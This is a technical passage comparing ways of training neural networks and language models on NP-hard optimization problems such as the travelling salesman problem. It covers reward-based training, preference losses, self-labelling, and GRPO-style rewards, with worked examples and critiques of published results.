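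| Optimality gap, per cent | Random, 100 cities | Random, 1,000 | Random, 10,000 | Benchmark, under 1,000 | Benchmark, 1,000 to 10,000 | Benchmark, 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| DRHG | 0.0003 | 0.42 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 4.46 |
| ICAM | 0.15 | 1.65 | – | 6.53 | 16.62 | 21.34 |
| L2R | – | 4.49 | 4.82 | 5.89 | 9.22 | 8.52 |
| Random insertion | 9.67 | 13.10 | 13.97 | 10.60 | 15.32 | 16.37 |

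LKH-3 scores zero on the random instances by definition, because Ba and colleagues measured the other solvers against its tours. For the benchmarks they used the best known tours. ICAM did worse than random insertion on the medium and large benchmarks, and it could handle only 19 of the 50 large ones. Some of the drop from its random-instance scores occurred because it had only one version of each benchmark map, instead of the eight it had for each random instance. Ba and colleagues attribute the weak benchmark results mainly to training on evenly scattered points, and they do not regard these results as a fundamental limit of learned solvers.

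Learned solvers can be much faster than LKH-3. L2R took 153 seconds on average for a large benchmark instance, while LKH-3 took about four hours to reach its best tour. But random insertion took only nine seconds. Its tours were 16 per cent too long, compared with 8.5 per cent for L2R, so L2R is useful mainly to someone who would accept the smaller error but not the larger one.

Two other papers report better results on random instances. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reduced the gap at 1,000 cities from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent by enlarging the part of the network that picks the next city. The solver in *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers* (2026) matches LKH-3's combination of speed and quality at 1,000 cities, on instances drawn the same way as its training data.

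Whether a learned solver beats a heuristic also depends on the heuristic. Davidovitch and colleagues' reward-trained model narrowly beat HGS on deliveries to 10,000 customers, but HGS is a weak standard at that size. In Ba and colleagues' benchmarks with at least that many customers, its routes were 7.9 per cent longer than the best known, while those of another heuristic, AILS-II, were only 1.6 per cent longer.

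### When the sampled tours are nearly equal

When length is the reward, the gradients weaken as the policy improves. An untrained policy produces tours of very different lengths, which give clear gradients, but a good policy's tours are all nearly the same length. If the three tours of the four-city example had lengths 14, 14.01 and 14.02, the gradients on their logits would be +0.0033, 0 and −0.0033. These still push towards the shortest tour, but over 300 times more weakly than with the original lengths.

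Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, argue that this is why training with REINFORCE slows down and gets stuck. However, Kool and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues use Adam, which adjusts its step size to the recent size of the gradients and so offsets part of a general decline in their size. Adam cannot restore the balance between instances, though, so those whose sampled tours still differ widely in length dominate each batch over those whose tours are nearly equal.

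The remedy that Pan and colleagues propose is to ignore how much shorter a tour is and learn only which of two tours is shorter. If t is shorter than t′, the loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

−log σ(α[log p(t) − log p(t′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss is small when the policy gives the shorter tour a much higher probability than the longer one. The positive number α sets how sharply the loss changes with the ratio of the two probabilities.

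The formula follows from a modified goal, which is to maximize the average reward plus α times the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over tours. The best policy for this goal makes p(t) proportional to e to the power of R(t)/α. Calculating p(t) itself would require summing such terms over every tour, which is infeasible. But this sum is the same for any two tours of an instance, so it cancels when we compare them, and the difference between their rewards equals α times the difference between log p(t) and log p(t′). Pan and colleagues get the loss above by substituting this expression for the reward difference into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that one competitor beats another.

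When two tours are equally likely, a training step raises the shorter one's logit by α/2 and lowers the longer one's by the same amount, before scaling by the step size. With α = 1, averaging over the three pairs of four-city tours gives changes of +1/3 for the shortest tour, 0 for the middle one and −1/3 for the longest. Lengths of 14, 18 and 20 give the same values as lengths of 14, 14.01 and 14.02. As the policy favours the shorter tour of a pair more strongly, that pair changes the logits less.

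Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* that REINFORCE with a shared mean baseline can also be written as a sum over pairs of tours. For each pair, it raises the probability of the shorter tour and lowers that of the longer one, with a weight proportional to the difference in length. Preference optimization uses the same pairs with different weights.

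Pan and colleagues retrained several existing networks with the new loss, without changing their architectures. At 100 cities, POMO's gap fell from 0.15 to 0.07 per cent and that of Kool and colleagues' network fell from 3.40 to 2.86 per cent. At 20 cities, the gap of Kool and colleagues' network rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.33 per cent. Training was 1.5 to 2.5 times faster, and for POMO 80 epochs with the new loss were about as good as 200 with REINFORCE.

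The new loss barely improved results on instances unlike the training data. On benchmark instances with up to 1,002 cities, a network designed to handle such differences improved from 3.08 to 3.00 per cent. BQ-NCO, a network trained on labels, reached 2.22 per cent on the same benchmark, but its design also differs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

Ignoring the size of a difference also discards information that the checker easily computes. A pair of tours that differ in length by 0.01 counts as much as a pair that differ by 10. Zhang and colleagues therefore give more weight to pairs with larger differences, relative to the average difference in the batch. On problems where the solver also chooses which places to visit, and sampled answers vary more in quality, this weighting consistently did better than both unweighted preferences and policy gradients.

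Another advantage of comparing pairs is that the better tour need not come from the policy. Basic REINFORCE requires tours sampled from the current policy, because its gradient is an average over them. Pan and colleagues finished POMO's training by applying a few steps of 2-opt to each sampled tour and training the network to prefer the improved version. This reduced the gap at 100 cities to 0.03 per cent, and the finished network doesn't need 2-opt to solve new instances.

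## Training on the best answer found so far

A policy gradient uses the reward of every sampled tour. *Self-labelling* uses the rewards only to pick the best tour, then trains the network on it as if it were a label from a solver.

### Sampling, choosing and imitating

One round of self-labelling has four steps:

1. Generate random instances.
2. Sample several answers to each instance from the current policy.
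3. Score the answers with the checker and keep the best feasible one.
4. Train the network on that answer as a label, by minimizing −log p(t) for the chosen answer t.

The next round samples from the updated policy, so the labels improve as the network does.

Suppose the policy gives each of the three four-city tours a probability of 1/3, and the program samples two tours per round. The tour of length 14 becomes the label unless both samples miss it, so its chance is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. The tour of length 18 has a chance of 3/9, and the tour of length 20, which has to come up twice, has a chance of 1/9. If training makes the policy match these frequencies exactly, it improves as follows:

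| | Length 14 | Length 18 | Length 20 | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 17.33 |
| After one round | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 16.00 |
| After two rounds | 80.2% | 18.5% | 1.2% | 14.81 |
| After three rounds | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0.02% | 14.16 |

After three rounds, one sample is as good as the best of 2³ = 8 samples from the original policy. Real networks match the frequencies only roughly. They also usually train on new instances in each round, so they have to learn what good tours on different maps have in common.

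The checker only has to identify the best answer. The percentages in the table would be the same for lengths of 14, 14.01 and 14.02, so the training signal doesn't shrink when answers are close in length, as it does with REINFORCE. The checker could even be a person who can rank answers but not measure them.

However, self-labelling discards the other samples, and the best sample may still be poor. Suppose the two samples have lengths 18 and 20. Training on the tour of length 18 raises its logit and lowers the other two, so the optimal tour, of length 14, becomes less likely only because the program didn't sample it. REINFORCE, with the mean of the two rewards as its baseline, would raise the logit for 18, lower the logit for 20 by the same amount and leave the optimal tour's logit unchanged. If both samples had length 20, REINFORCE would change nothing, while self-labelling would make the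 worst tour more likely. Self-labelling therefore needs enough varied samples to include good answers.

### Self-labelling for factory schedules

*Self-Labeling the Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (Corsini, Porrello and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on factory schedules. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, and a machine can handle only one operation at a time. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, but a program can compute the finishing time of a proposed schedule by stepping through it.

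They call their method SLIM, for Self-Labeling Improvement Method. It sampled 256 schedules for each of 30,000 random instances and trained on the one that finished earliest for each instance. Training took about 120 hours on one graphics processor. On 80 standard benchmark instances, the best of 128 sampled schedules was on average 8.4 per cent longer than the best known one. The strongest earlier network of this kind, trained on rewards, averaged 10.5 per cent with the same number of samples. Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, also averaged 8.4 per cent with a limit of an hour per instance, but Google's CP-SAT solver averaged 2.0 per cent with the same limit.

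Most of the improvement over the earlier network came from a better architecture. When Corsini and colleagues retrained the earlier design with self-labelling, its gap was 10.7 per cent, about the same as the 10.5 per cent it had reached with reward training. But reward training needed a curriculum that controlled the order of the training instances to reach that gap, and self-labelling did not. Without the curriculum, reward training gave a gap of 17.3 per cent.

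They also trained their own network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. Self-labelling improved the network faster and gave a better final result, even with only 32 samples per instance. They suggest PPO did worse because it rewarded each step according to the finishing time of the unfinished schedule, which can be a poor predictor of the complete schedule's finishing time. They didn't test this explanation and don't claim that self-labelling is better than PPO in general.

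### How the program samples

A label can be no better than the best sample, and ordinary sampling often wastes attempts by drawing the same solution again. Pirnay and Grimm (2024), in *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, cite an earlier test that drew 1,280 tours per instance from a trained network. About 88 per cent of the tours were duplicates for instances with 50 cities, and 17 per cent for those with 100.

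Sampling *without replacement* prevents this. In the four-city example, an untrained policy that starts at A is equally likely to choose any of six orders. After drawing A–B–C–D, the program subtracts that order's probability of 1/6 from the order itself and from each partial tour that leads to it, so it can't draw the same order again. The probability of going to B first falls from 1/3 to (1/3 − 1/6) / (5/6) = 1/5. The program can still draw A–D–C–B, which is the same tour in the opposite direction.

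Pirnay and Grimm drew 128 tours for each instance in four rounds of 32. Their full method, Gumbeldore, also adjusts the probabilities between rounds, making the choices in better-than-average tours more likely and those in worse ones less likely. The adjustment depends on the differences in length, so a ranking of the tours is not enough to compute it, although the network still trains only on the best tour. The researchers also had to choose the adjustment's step size separately for each kind of problem.

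To guard against bad labels, the program samples from a frozen copy of the network and replaces the copy only when the current network does better on separate instances.

Self-labelling also made it practical to train larger networks. POMO's network computes its description of the cities once, but newer ones recompute it after every choice. Luo, Lin and colleagues introduced one such network, LEHD, in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (2023). They judged it impractical to train LEHD on rewards because a policy gradient needs complete tours, and the calculations for every step of a tour take too much memory and computing. With self-labelling, the program can sample tours without storing those calculations and then train the network on random pieces of the best tour.

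Pirnay and Grimm used BQ-NCO, another network of this type, to compare their labels with a million optimal tours from Concorde. They later replaced Gumbeldore with a simpler method in *Take a Step and Reconsider* (2024). The program samples 64 tours, follows the best one for ten cities, samples 64 new ways to continue from there, and repeats this until the tour is complete. This method needs only comparisons between tours. The table gives the optimality gap of a single greedy tour after training on 100-city problems.

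| Source of the labels | 100 cities | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 0.40% | 0.60% | 0.98% | 1.72% |
| Own tours, without replacement | 0.44% | 0.73% | 1.39% | 2.34% |
| Own tours, Gumbeldore | 0.41% | 0.64% | 1.12% | 2.11% |
| Own tours, step by step | 0.37% | 0.60% | 1.10% | – |

The methods in the two middle rows used the same number of samples, so the difference between them shows the effect of Gumbeldore's adjustments. The step-by-step method did roughly as much work per instance as sampling 350 complete tours, which may explain part of its advantage.

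LEHD did clearly better when trained on its own labels than on Concorde's. At 100 cities, the gap was 0.39 per cent with labels from step-by-step sampling and 0.58 per cent with Concorde's. Concorde's labels were optimal, so label quality can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that self-labelling kept generating new instances, while the network trained on Concorde's labels reused the same million. The network's own tours may also be easier for it to imitate, but the experiments don't separate these explanations.

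Solver labels kept an advantage on deliveries with several vans. At 100 customers, BQ-NCO trained on labels from HGS had a gap of 3.03 per cent, compared with 3.26 for Gumbeldore and 2.96 for the step-by-step method. At 500 customers, the gaps were 3.75, 3.89 and 5.77 per cent respectively. The larger instances also had vans of a different capacity. Pirnay and Grimm suggest that a network learns to handle such changes better from solutions that fill the vans well, which the network's own solutions may not do.

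For factory schedules with 15 jobs on 15 machines, the gap was 12.1 per cent with plain sampling without replacement and 9.6 per cent with Gumbeldore. For 30 jobs on 20 machines, there was no real difference between the two. The step-by-step method reached a gap of 7.7 per cent on the smaller problems, but Pirnay and Grimm trained that network for 450 epochs instead of 100.

### Improving a long tour in pieces

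When an instance has tens of thousands of cities, sampling many complete tours takes too long. The program can instead improve one tour piece by piece. Every piece of an optimal tour is the shortest path through its cities between its two ends, because a shorter path would shorten the whole tour. The program can therefore rebuild a piece and keep the shorter version without measuring the rest of the tour.

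Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Self-Improved Learning for Scalable Neural Combinatorial Optimization* to make labels for instances with up to 100,000 cities. Their program cuts pieces of up to 1,000 cities from a tour, has the network rebuild them, and puts the shorter versions back. After 100 rounds, the network trains on the improved tours, and the cycle repeats. At the largest sizes, they used only 100 training instances. Before the first cycle, they trained the network on rewards for 20-city instances for about 15 hours.

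After 1,000 rounds of rebuilding, the trained networks' tours were 0.81 per cent longer than those of LKH-3 at 1,000 cities, 2.00 per cent longer at 10,000 and 2.95 per cent longer at 100,000. At the largest size, the 16 test instances took the networks two hours and LKH-3 25 hours. For deliveries to 100,000 customers, 50 rounds were enough to find routes 0.52 per cent shorter than those of HGS, although HGS is a weak baseline at that size.

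### Improving on a solver's labels

Training a network only to imitate a solver doesn't reward it for finding better answers than the solver's. If the program replaces a label whenever the network finds a better answer, the labels can become better than the solver's answers. *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Zhang and Swoboda, September 2026) tested this on the *maximum independent set* problem, which is to choose as many points of a graph as possible without choosing two that are directly connected. The problem is NP-hard, but a program can easily count the chosen points and check that no two are connected.

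They used a small *recursive* network, which applies the same few layers repeatedly to improve its answer. The training set contained 16,384 random graphs of 700 to 800 points, with labels from ten-second runs of KaMIS, a heuristic solver. The table gives the gap between the network's results on test graphs, with ten parallel attempts per graph, and those of 24-second KaMIS runs.

| Labels | Gap |
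|---|---|
| KaMIS | 2.53% |
| KaMIS, then the network's own better answers | 1.11% |
| The network's own answers from the start | 1.43% |

KaMIS left room for improvement. On the test graphs, its ten-second runs found 44.63 points on average and its longer runs found 44.87, while the best search method in the comparison found 45.27. In the second row of the table, the network attempted every training graph again every 200 epochs, and a new answer replaced the label only if it was larger. By the end, about 16 per cent of the labels were better than those from KaMIS, by one point on average. Because the network trained on thousands of graphs at once, it could presumably apply what it learned from KaMIS's better answers to graphs where KaMIS had done badly.

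Even so, none of the three networks in the table beat KaMIS on the test graphs. Its ten-second runs were only about 0.5 per cent behind its longer ones, while the best network was 1.11 per cent behind them. That network overtook both only with many more attempts. With 200 per graph, it found 45.04 points on average, but took about six minutes per graph on a graphics processor.

It is also unclear how much of the drop from 2.53 to 1.11 per cent came from the new labels, because the second network trained for 3,000 more epochs than the first. Zhang and Swoboda do not report a run with those extra epochs on the KaMIS labels. The network without solver labels also trained for longer, about 14,000 epochs compared with 10,000 for the one trained only on KaMIS labels.

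On the TSP with 500 cities, training on tours from the solver LKH-3 gave a gap of 0.11 per cent, while training on the network's own tours from the start gave 2.26 per cent, despite four times as many epochs. LKH-3's tours are nearly optimal, so the network could hardly improve on them. The network's own labels began about 10 per cent longer than LKH-3's tours and were still nearly 2 per cent longer at the end. The number of good answers may matter too, since a random graph usually has many largest independent sets, while random points in a square almost always have a single shortest tour.

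This seems to conflict with Pirnay and Grimm's results, where labels the network made itself were about as good as Concorde's. But they trained on 100-city problems, where good tours are easier to find, and their network chose one city at a time. Zhang and Swoboda's network scores all roads at once, and a separate procedure assembles the tour from them.

They also found that the program should produce labels the same way it will later produce answers. At test time, it added two points to the set, removed them and their neighbours from the graph, and ran the network again on the rest. For a network trained on KaMIS labels, this reduced the gap by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with choosing the whole set at once. But when the network's own labels came from choosing the whole set at once, the same procedure made its answers 1 to 3 points worse. The researchers suspect that the network had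 learned which points belonged to one particular set, rather than which points were safe to choose first.

### Labels and rewards on the same network

Comparisons between training on labels and training on rewards often use a different network for each. Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019), in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, avoided this by training Kool and colleagues' network both ways, once to imitate optimal tours and once using REINFORCE with a rollout baseline. The table gives the gaps for both versions after training and testing on 100 cities. *Beam search* builds many tours in parallel and keeps the most probable partial tours at each step.

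| Way of producing a tour | Trained on labels | Trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy tour | 10.6% | 4.9% |
| Best of 1,280 samples | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Beam search, 1,280 partial tours | 0.4% | 2.9% |

Training on rewards worked better when the program built a single greedy tour, while training on labels worked better when it could try many. A likely reason is that the two networks were trained on different partial tours. The network trained on labels only continued optimal partial tours, so it was never trained to recover from its own early mistakes. The network trained on rewards built its own tours during training, so it learned to continue from imperfect beginnings. One mistake matters less when the program can make many attempts.

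Joshi and colleagues concluded that training on rewards also makes a network better at handling instances of other sizes. When they trained on 20 cities, greedy tours of 100 cities were 32.3 per cent too long with labels and 15.2 per cent with rewards. The network trained on rewards also did better on instances of 150 to 500 cities with every method of producing tours, although neither network came close to the optimum. But some of their results favoured labels. When they trained on 100 cities and tested on 50 with beam search, tours were 0.2 per cent too long with labels and 2.3 per cent with rewards.

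The training data differed too. The network trained on labels saw the same million instances in each of 100 epochs, while the one trained on rewards saw a hundred million different ones. Repetition may have made the first network rely too much on details of its training set.

Later results suggest that the network's design matters more than the source of the signal. Pirnay and Grimm compared two networks trained on 100 cities and tested on 1,000. POMO, trained on rewards, had a gap of 40.6 per cent, while BQ-NCO, trained on Concorde's labels, had a gap of 1.72 per cent. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Joshi and colleagues' conclusion, but the two networks are very different. LEHD can also be trained on rewards if the instances are small enough. After such training on 20 cities, its greedy tours had a gap of 0.274 per cent at that size and 5.463 per cent at 100 cities. Kool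 and colleagues' network, also trained on rewards with 20 cities, had a gap of 15.2 per cent in the same test.

A network trained on rewards can also supply the first labels. Luo and colleagues trained LEHD with rewards on instances of 20 cities, then used it to find tours for 200,000 instances of 100 cities. They improved these tours by rebuilding pieces of them and trained LEHD on the results. Its gap at 100 cities was 1.07 per cent, much better than after reward training on 20 cities alone but worse than the 0.58 per cent it reached with Concorde's labels. Gumbeldore, which used no reward training, reached 0.40 per cent.

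In the most recent of these comparisons, *Complexity Scaling Laws for Neural Models using Combinatorial Optimization*, Weissman, Krumdick and Abbott (2025) measured how much computing each method needs. They trained networks of twelve sizes, from about 60,000 to 6 million adjustable values, on 20-city instances. They trained each size once from rewards, with PPO, and once from optimal tours. For both methods, the average difference in length between the network's tours and the optimal ones fell roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computing and α is a constant fitted to the results. A larger α means that extra computing helps more.

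Labels had the larger α for compute, so they were more efficient at the sizes tested. Both methods benefited similarly from a larger network. The fits suggest that labels might also do better with larger networks, but Weissman and colleagues did only one training run per size, so they couldn't tell whether that difference was real.

Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, found that both methods needed about the same number of training batches. The two findings are compatible because each batch takes more computation with rewards. The network has to build tours before learning from them, and a rollout baseline requires a second tour for each instance. The studies also agree about single tours. When Weissman and colleagues kept the network's size fixed and increased the number of cities, training on labels was still not better than training on rewards at 30 cities.

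The advantage in computing also depends on labels being quick to compute. Weissman and colleagues used 12.8 million optimal tours at each size. Concorde can find that many 20-city tours in about four hours, at a millisecond each. For 1,000 cities, Zhang and Swoboda list 187 seconds per tour, so Concorde would need about 76 years.

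## Rewarding language models for answers to NP-hard problems

Each network described so far does one job, such as building tours or schedules. A language model reads a problem as text and writes its answer as text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, so it is also a policy over replies, and policy gradients work on it in the same way. But usually no mask blocks invalid choices, so the model can write a tour that skips a city and has to learn from the reward not to.

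*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on rewards computed by a program rather than by a person or a learned judge. Researchers have used it mostly for mathematics and programming.

### Comparing replies within a group

A widely used method for RLVR is *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues published in 2024. It samples a group of replies to the same problem, computes the reward R of each, and turns the rewards into *advantages*:

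A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two of eight replies are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct reply has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong reply has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct replies and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

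POMO also subtracts the group's mean, using its hundred tours per instance. *DéjàQ* (2026) notes that this removes the need for a critic network, which PPO requires. Dividing by the standard deviation counteracts the weak gradients that appear when rewards are nearly equal. If the reward is minus the length, tours of length 14, 14.01 and 14.02 get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as tours of length 14, 16 and 18.

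GRPO also limits how fast the model changes. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. For each token, training maximizes

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip keeps r within the given range. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good reply gains nothing from becoming more than 20 per cent likelier than it was at sampling. A penalty also grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before training.

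### Rewards that need a known answer

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual form of RLVR, in which a program extracts the final answer from a marked place in the reply. The reward is 1 if that answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike imitation, this doesn't require anyone to write out the reasoning, but someone still has to know the correct answer.

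*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives a more general form, in which any fixed checking program, such as a set of tests for code, can compute the reward. However, tests for ordinary programming problems usually list inputs with their correct outputs, which someone had to find first.

The same requirement appears when researchers train models on optimization. In *PEARL* (2026), a model turns a problem described in words into code for a solver and earns the reward if the solver returns the right optimal value, so every training instance needs a verified optimal value. A match does not prove that the code is right. For the four cities, code that omits the single-loop requirement could still return 14, because 14 is also the lower bound.

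Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NPG-Muse*, trained models to answer three NP-hard problems directly, including the TSP. The reward is 2 for an optimal tour, −1 for an infeasible one, and 0.5 × (optimal length / length)² for any other. On the four cities, the tours of length 14, 18 and 20 would earn 2, 0.30 and 0.245. A tour only slightly longer than the optimum earns just under 0.5, so most of the reward depends on finding the exact optimum. A solver has to compute that optimum for every training instance. They trained only on small instances, with four to nine cities for the TSP. Nine cities have 20,160 possible tours, and a program can list them all.

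### A ratio to a heuristic's answer

*NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a heuristic solver's answer in place of the optimum. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended the work, but the trained model has the same scores in both papers, so they count as one line of evidence. The work covers ten NP-hard tasks, including the TSP, meeting scheduling, graph colouring and knapsack packing. For the TSP, the heuristic builds nearest-neighbour tours from several starting cities and improves them by local search (using 2-opt moves, according to *Forge*).

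The reward has two parts. The first is +1 for a reply in the required format and −1 for any other reply. The second is −1.5 for an infeasible answer and a ratio for a feasible one. This ratio is the heuristic's value divided by the model's for tasks where smaller is better, such as the TSP, and is inverted for tasks where larger is better. The table shows scores for four well-formatted replies for the four cities.

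| Reply | Length | Reward if the heuristic found 14 | Reward if the heuristic found 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C–D–A | 14 | 1 + 1.00 = 2.00 | 1 + 1.29 = 2.29 |
| A–B–D–C–A | 18 | 1 + 0.78 = 1.78 | 1 + 1.00 = 2.00 |
| A–C–B–D–A | 20 | 1 + 0.70 = 1.70 | 1 + 0.90 = 1.90 |
| A–B–C–B–A | infeasible | 1 − 1.50 = −0.50 | 1 − 1.50 = −0.50 |

On the four cities, 2-opt always ends at a tour of length 14, but on larger instances a model could find a shorter tour than 2-opt does, as in the last column. Both papers give the ratio's range as 0 to 1, but their formula has no cap and can produce a ratio of 1.29. If the training code capped the ratio at 1, the tours of length 14 and 18 would both earn 2.00, and training would stop favouring the shorter one.

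One result in *Forge* suggests that at least the test scores had no cap. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave feasible answers to 97.0 per cent of the meeting-schedule instances, and its mean ratio was 97.5 per cent, with infeasible answers counted as 0. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, some of its schedules must have scored above 1. The training code could still have capped rewards, but a cap would probably have made little difference to the model that Li and colleagues trained, because its answers were usually much worse than the heuristic's.

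GRPO can train on tour length without an optimal solution to compare with, although Li and colleagues argue in *Forge* that training without one has to fall back on pass/fail rewards. If a group contains only the three feasible tours, their advantages are +1.37, −0.38 and −0.99 in both columns of the table, because the length of the heuristic's tour multiplies every ratio by the same number and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A reward of 1 divided by the tour's length would give the same advantages without any heuristic.

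A poor heuristic therefore does less harm here than as a source of labels. The heuristic's value matters when a group also contains infeasible or badly formatted replies, because it determines how much differences in quality affect the reward relative to the fixed penalties.

### Feasible answers that are far from optimal

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They tested it on 100 instances of each task, larger than those in training. The TSP test instances had 45 to 55 cities. In the table, "mean quality" is the average ratio to the heuristic's answer, with infeasible answers counted as 0. The last column is the average quality of the feasible answers alone, calculated by dividing mean quality by the share of answers that were feasible. Each cell gives the figure before and after training.

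| Kind of task | Feasible | Mean quality | Quality when feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph problems | 11.0% → 89.7% | 3.1% → 27.8% | 28% → 31% |
| Meeting schedules | 40.0% → 85.0% | 19.8% → 43.5% | 50% → 51% |
| Splitting a graph | 67.0% → 99.0% | 34.0% → 53.8% | 51% → 54% |
| Selecting items | 26.7% → 93.7% | 15.2% → 79.1% | 57% → 84% |
| Route planning | 3.5% → 98.2% | 1.0% → 28.9% | 29% → 29% |
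| Average | 29.6% → 93.1% | 14.6% → 46.6% | 49% → 50% |

Nearly all of the gain in mean quality came from the model learning to obey the rules during training. Feasible answers became much better only in item selection. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model, since the untrained one may have given feasible answers mainly on easier instances. For route planning, the untrained model's 29 per cent is based on only about seven answers.

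In another run, a model trained only on the TSP gave a feasible tour for every test instance, with a mean quality of 29.0 per cent. A tour of that quality is roughly three and a half times as long as the heuristic's. Listing the cities in the order given also produces a feasible tour, without any search. Li and colleagues compare their model only with other language models, so it is unclear how much better its tours are than such a list.

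The reward may explain part of this. If the infeasible reply is in the same group as the three feasible tours, and the heuristic found a tour of length 14, the advantages become +0.75 for the shortest tour, +0.53 and +0.45 for the others, and −1.72 for the infeasible reply. Training then also makes the tour of length 20 more likely, though somewhat less strongly than the optimal one. While infeasible replies are common, training therefore mostly rewards feasibility. Once they are rare, differences in length should matter most, so something else must have held the model back. One possible cause is the limit of 4,096 tokens per reply during training, which leaves little room to search among the 1,225 distances of a 50-city instance.

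Other models gave fewer feasible answers but better ones. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025, had a mean quality of 76.9 and 79.9 per cent respectively. GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model; 62.1 per cent of its answers were feasible, and its mean quality was 36.2 per cent. The abstract of *Forge* gives GPT-4o's scores as 29.6 and 14.6 per cent, but the tables in both papers show that those scores belong to the untrained Qwen model.

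Li and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model to imitate 10,000 answers from a much larger model, all at least half as good as the heuristic's. The imitating model gave feasible answers to only 56.8 per cent of the test instances, but its mean quality was 43.0 per cent, almost as high as with rewards. Its feasible answers therefore had an average quality of about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the model trained on rewards. The contrast was even sharper in route planning, where 22.0 per cent of the imitating model's answers were feasible and its mean quality was 16.8 per cent. The model learned more about what a good answer looks like from good examples than from its own attempts, from which it learned mainly to avoid breaking the rules.

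*Forge* compares the ratio with simpler rewards on all ten tasks.

| Reward | Feasible | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 86.6% | 17.8% |
| Coarse, without the heuristic's value | 76.2% | 25.6% |
| Ratio to the heuristic's value | 93.1% | 46.6% |

Rewarding the ratio made mean quality 2.6 times as high as pass/fail rewards did. The difference was 28.8 percentage points, which the abstract calls an improvement of 28.8 per cent. After pass/fail training, the average feasible answer had about 21 per cent of the heuristic's quality, worse than before training, presumably because any feasible answer received full reward and careless ones are easier to write. Pass/fail rewards also stop being informative once nearly all replies are feasible. If 98.2 per cent are, all eight replies in a group pass 86 per cent of the time, and then every advantage is 0.

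The run without the heuristic's value doesn't refute the argument that GRPO can work without one. *Forge* describes its reward only as coarse, and a coarse reward can discard differences that a reward of 1 divided by the length would keep. In the experiments with the TSP alone, leaving out the heuristic lowered the results much less. Without it, 90.0 per cent of tours were feasible and mean quality was 25.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent and 29.0 per cent in the best run with it.

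### Ranking programs against each other

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiVER, a training method that uses no reference answers. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs, each meant to solve a whole class of instances. A checker runs them all on the same ten hidden instances, rejects invalid outputs and scores the rest. Training then compares the programs with one another.

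Lin and colleagues point out two faults in the obvious reward, a program's average score. One is *scale dominance*, in which instances with larger numbers dominate the average. Suppose two programs each solve a small and a large TSP instance. The first finds tours of length 14 and 9,000, and the second finds tours of length 18 and 8,950. The second gets the higher reward because its average length is 4,484 and the first's is 4,507, even though its tour was 29 per cent longer on the small instance and only 0.6 per cent shorter on the large one.

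*Frequency dominance* arises because GRPO assigns credit to each reply separately. Suppose that of eight programs, one finds a tour of length 14, five find tours of length 18, and two fail and are counted as length 40. The mean is 23, so the best program beats it by 9, while the five beat it by 5 each, or 25 in total. If the five are small variations on one common heuristic, training strengthens that heuristic more than the better program. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this imbalance, because it scales every advantage by the same factor.

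The imbalance would correct itself if the better program kept appearing. Once the failures are gone, a group might contain one tour of length 14 and seven of length 18. The mean is 17.5, so the shorter tour is 3.5 better than the mean and the others are each 0.5 worse. But the common heuristic could crowd out the rare program before that happens.

RiVER replaces scores with ranks, worked out separately for each instance. With G programs in the group, a program's reward on an instance is

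- −1 if it fails,
- 1 if it alone ranks first,
- otherwise (G − 1 − rank)/(G − 3), limited to between 0 and 1, minus 0.5.

Tied programs each get the average of the ranks they occupy. In the example, the five tours of length 18 occupy ranks 2 to 6, so each has rank 4 and a reward of (8 − 1 − 4)/5 − 0.5 = 0.1.

| Programs | Length | Better than the mean by | Total | RiVER reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
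| 1 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 18 | 5 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | failed (40) | −17 | −34 | −1 | −2 |

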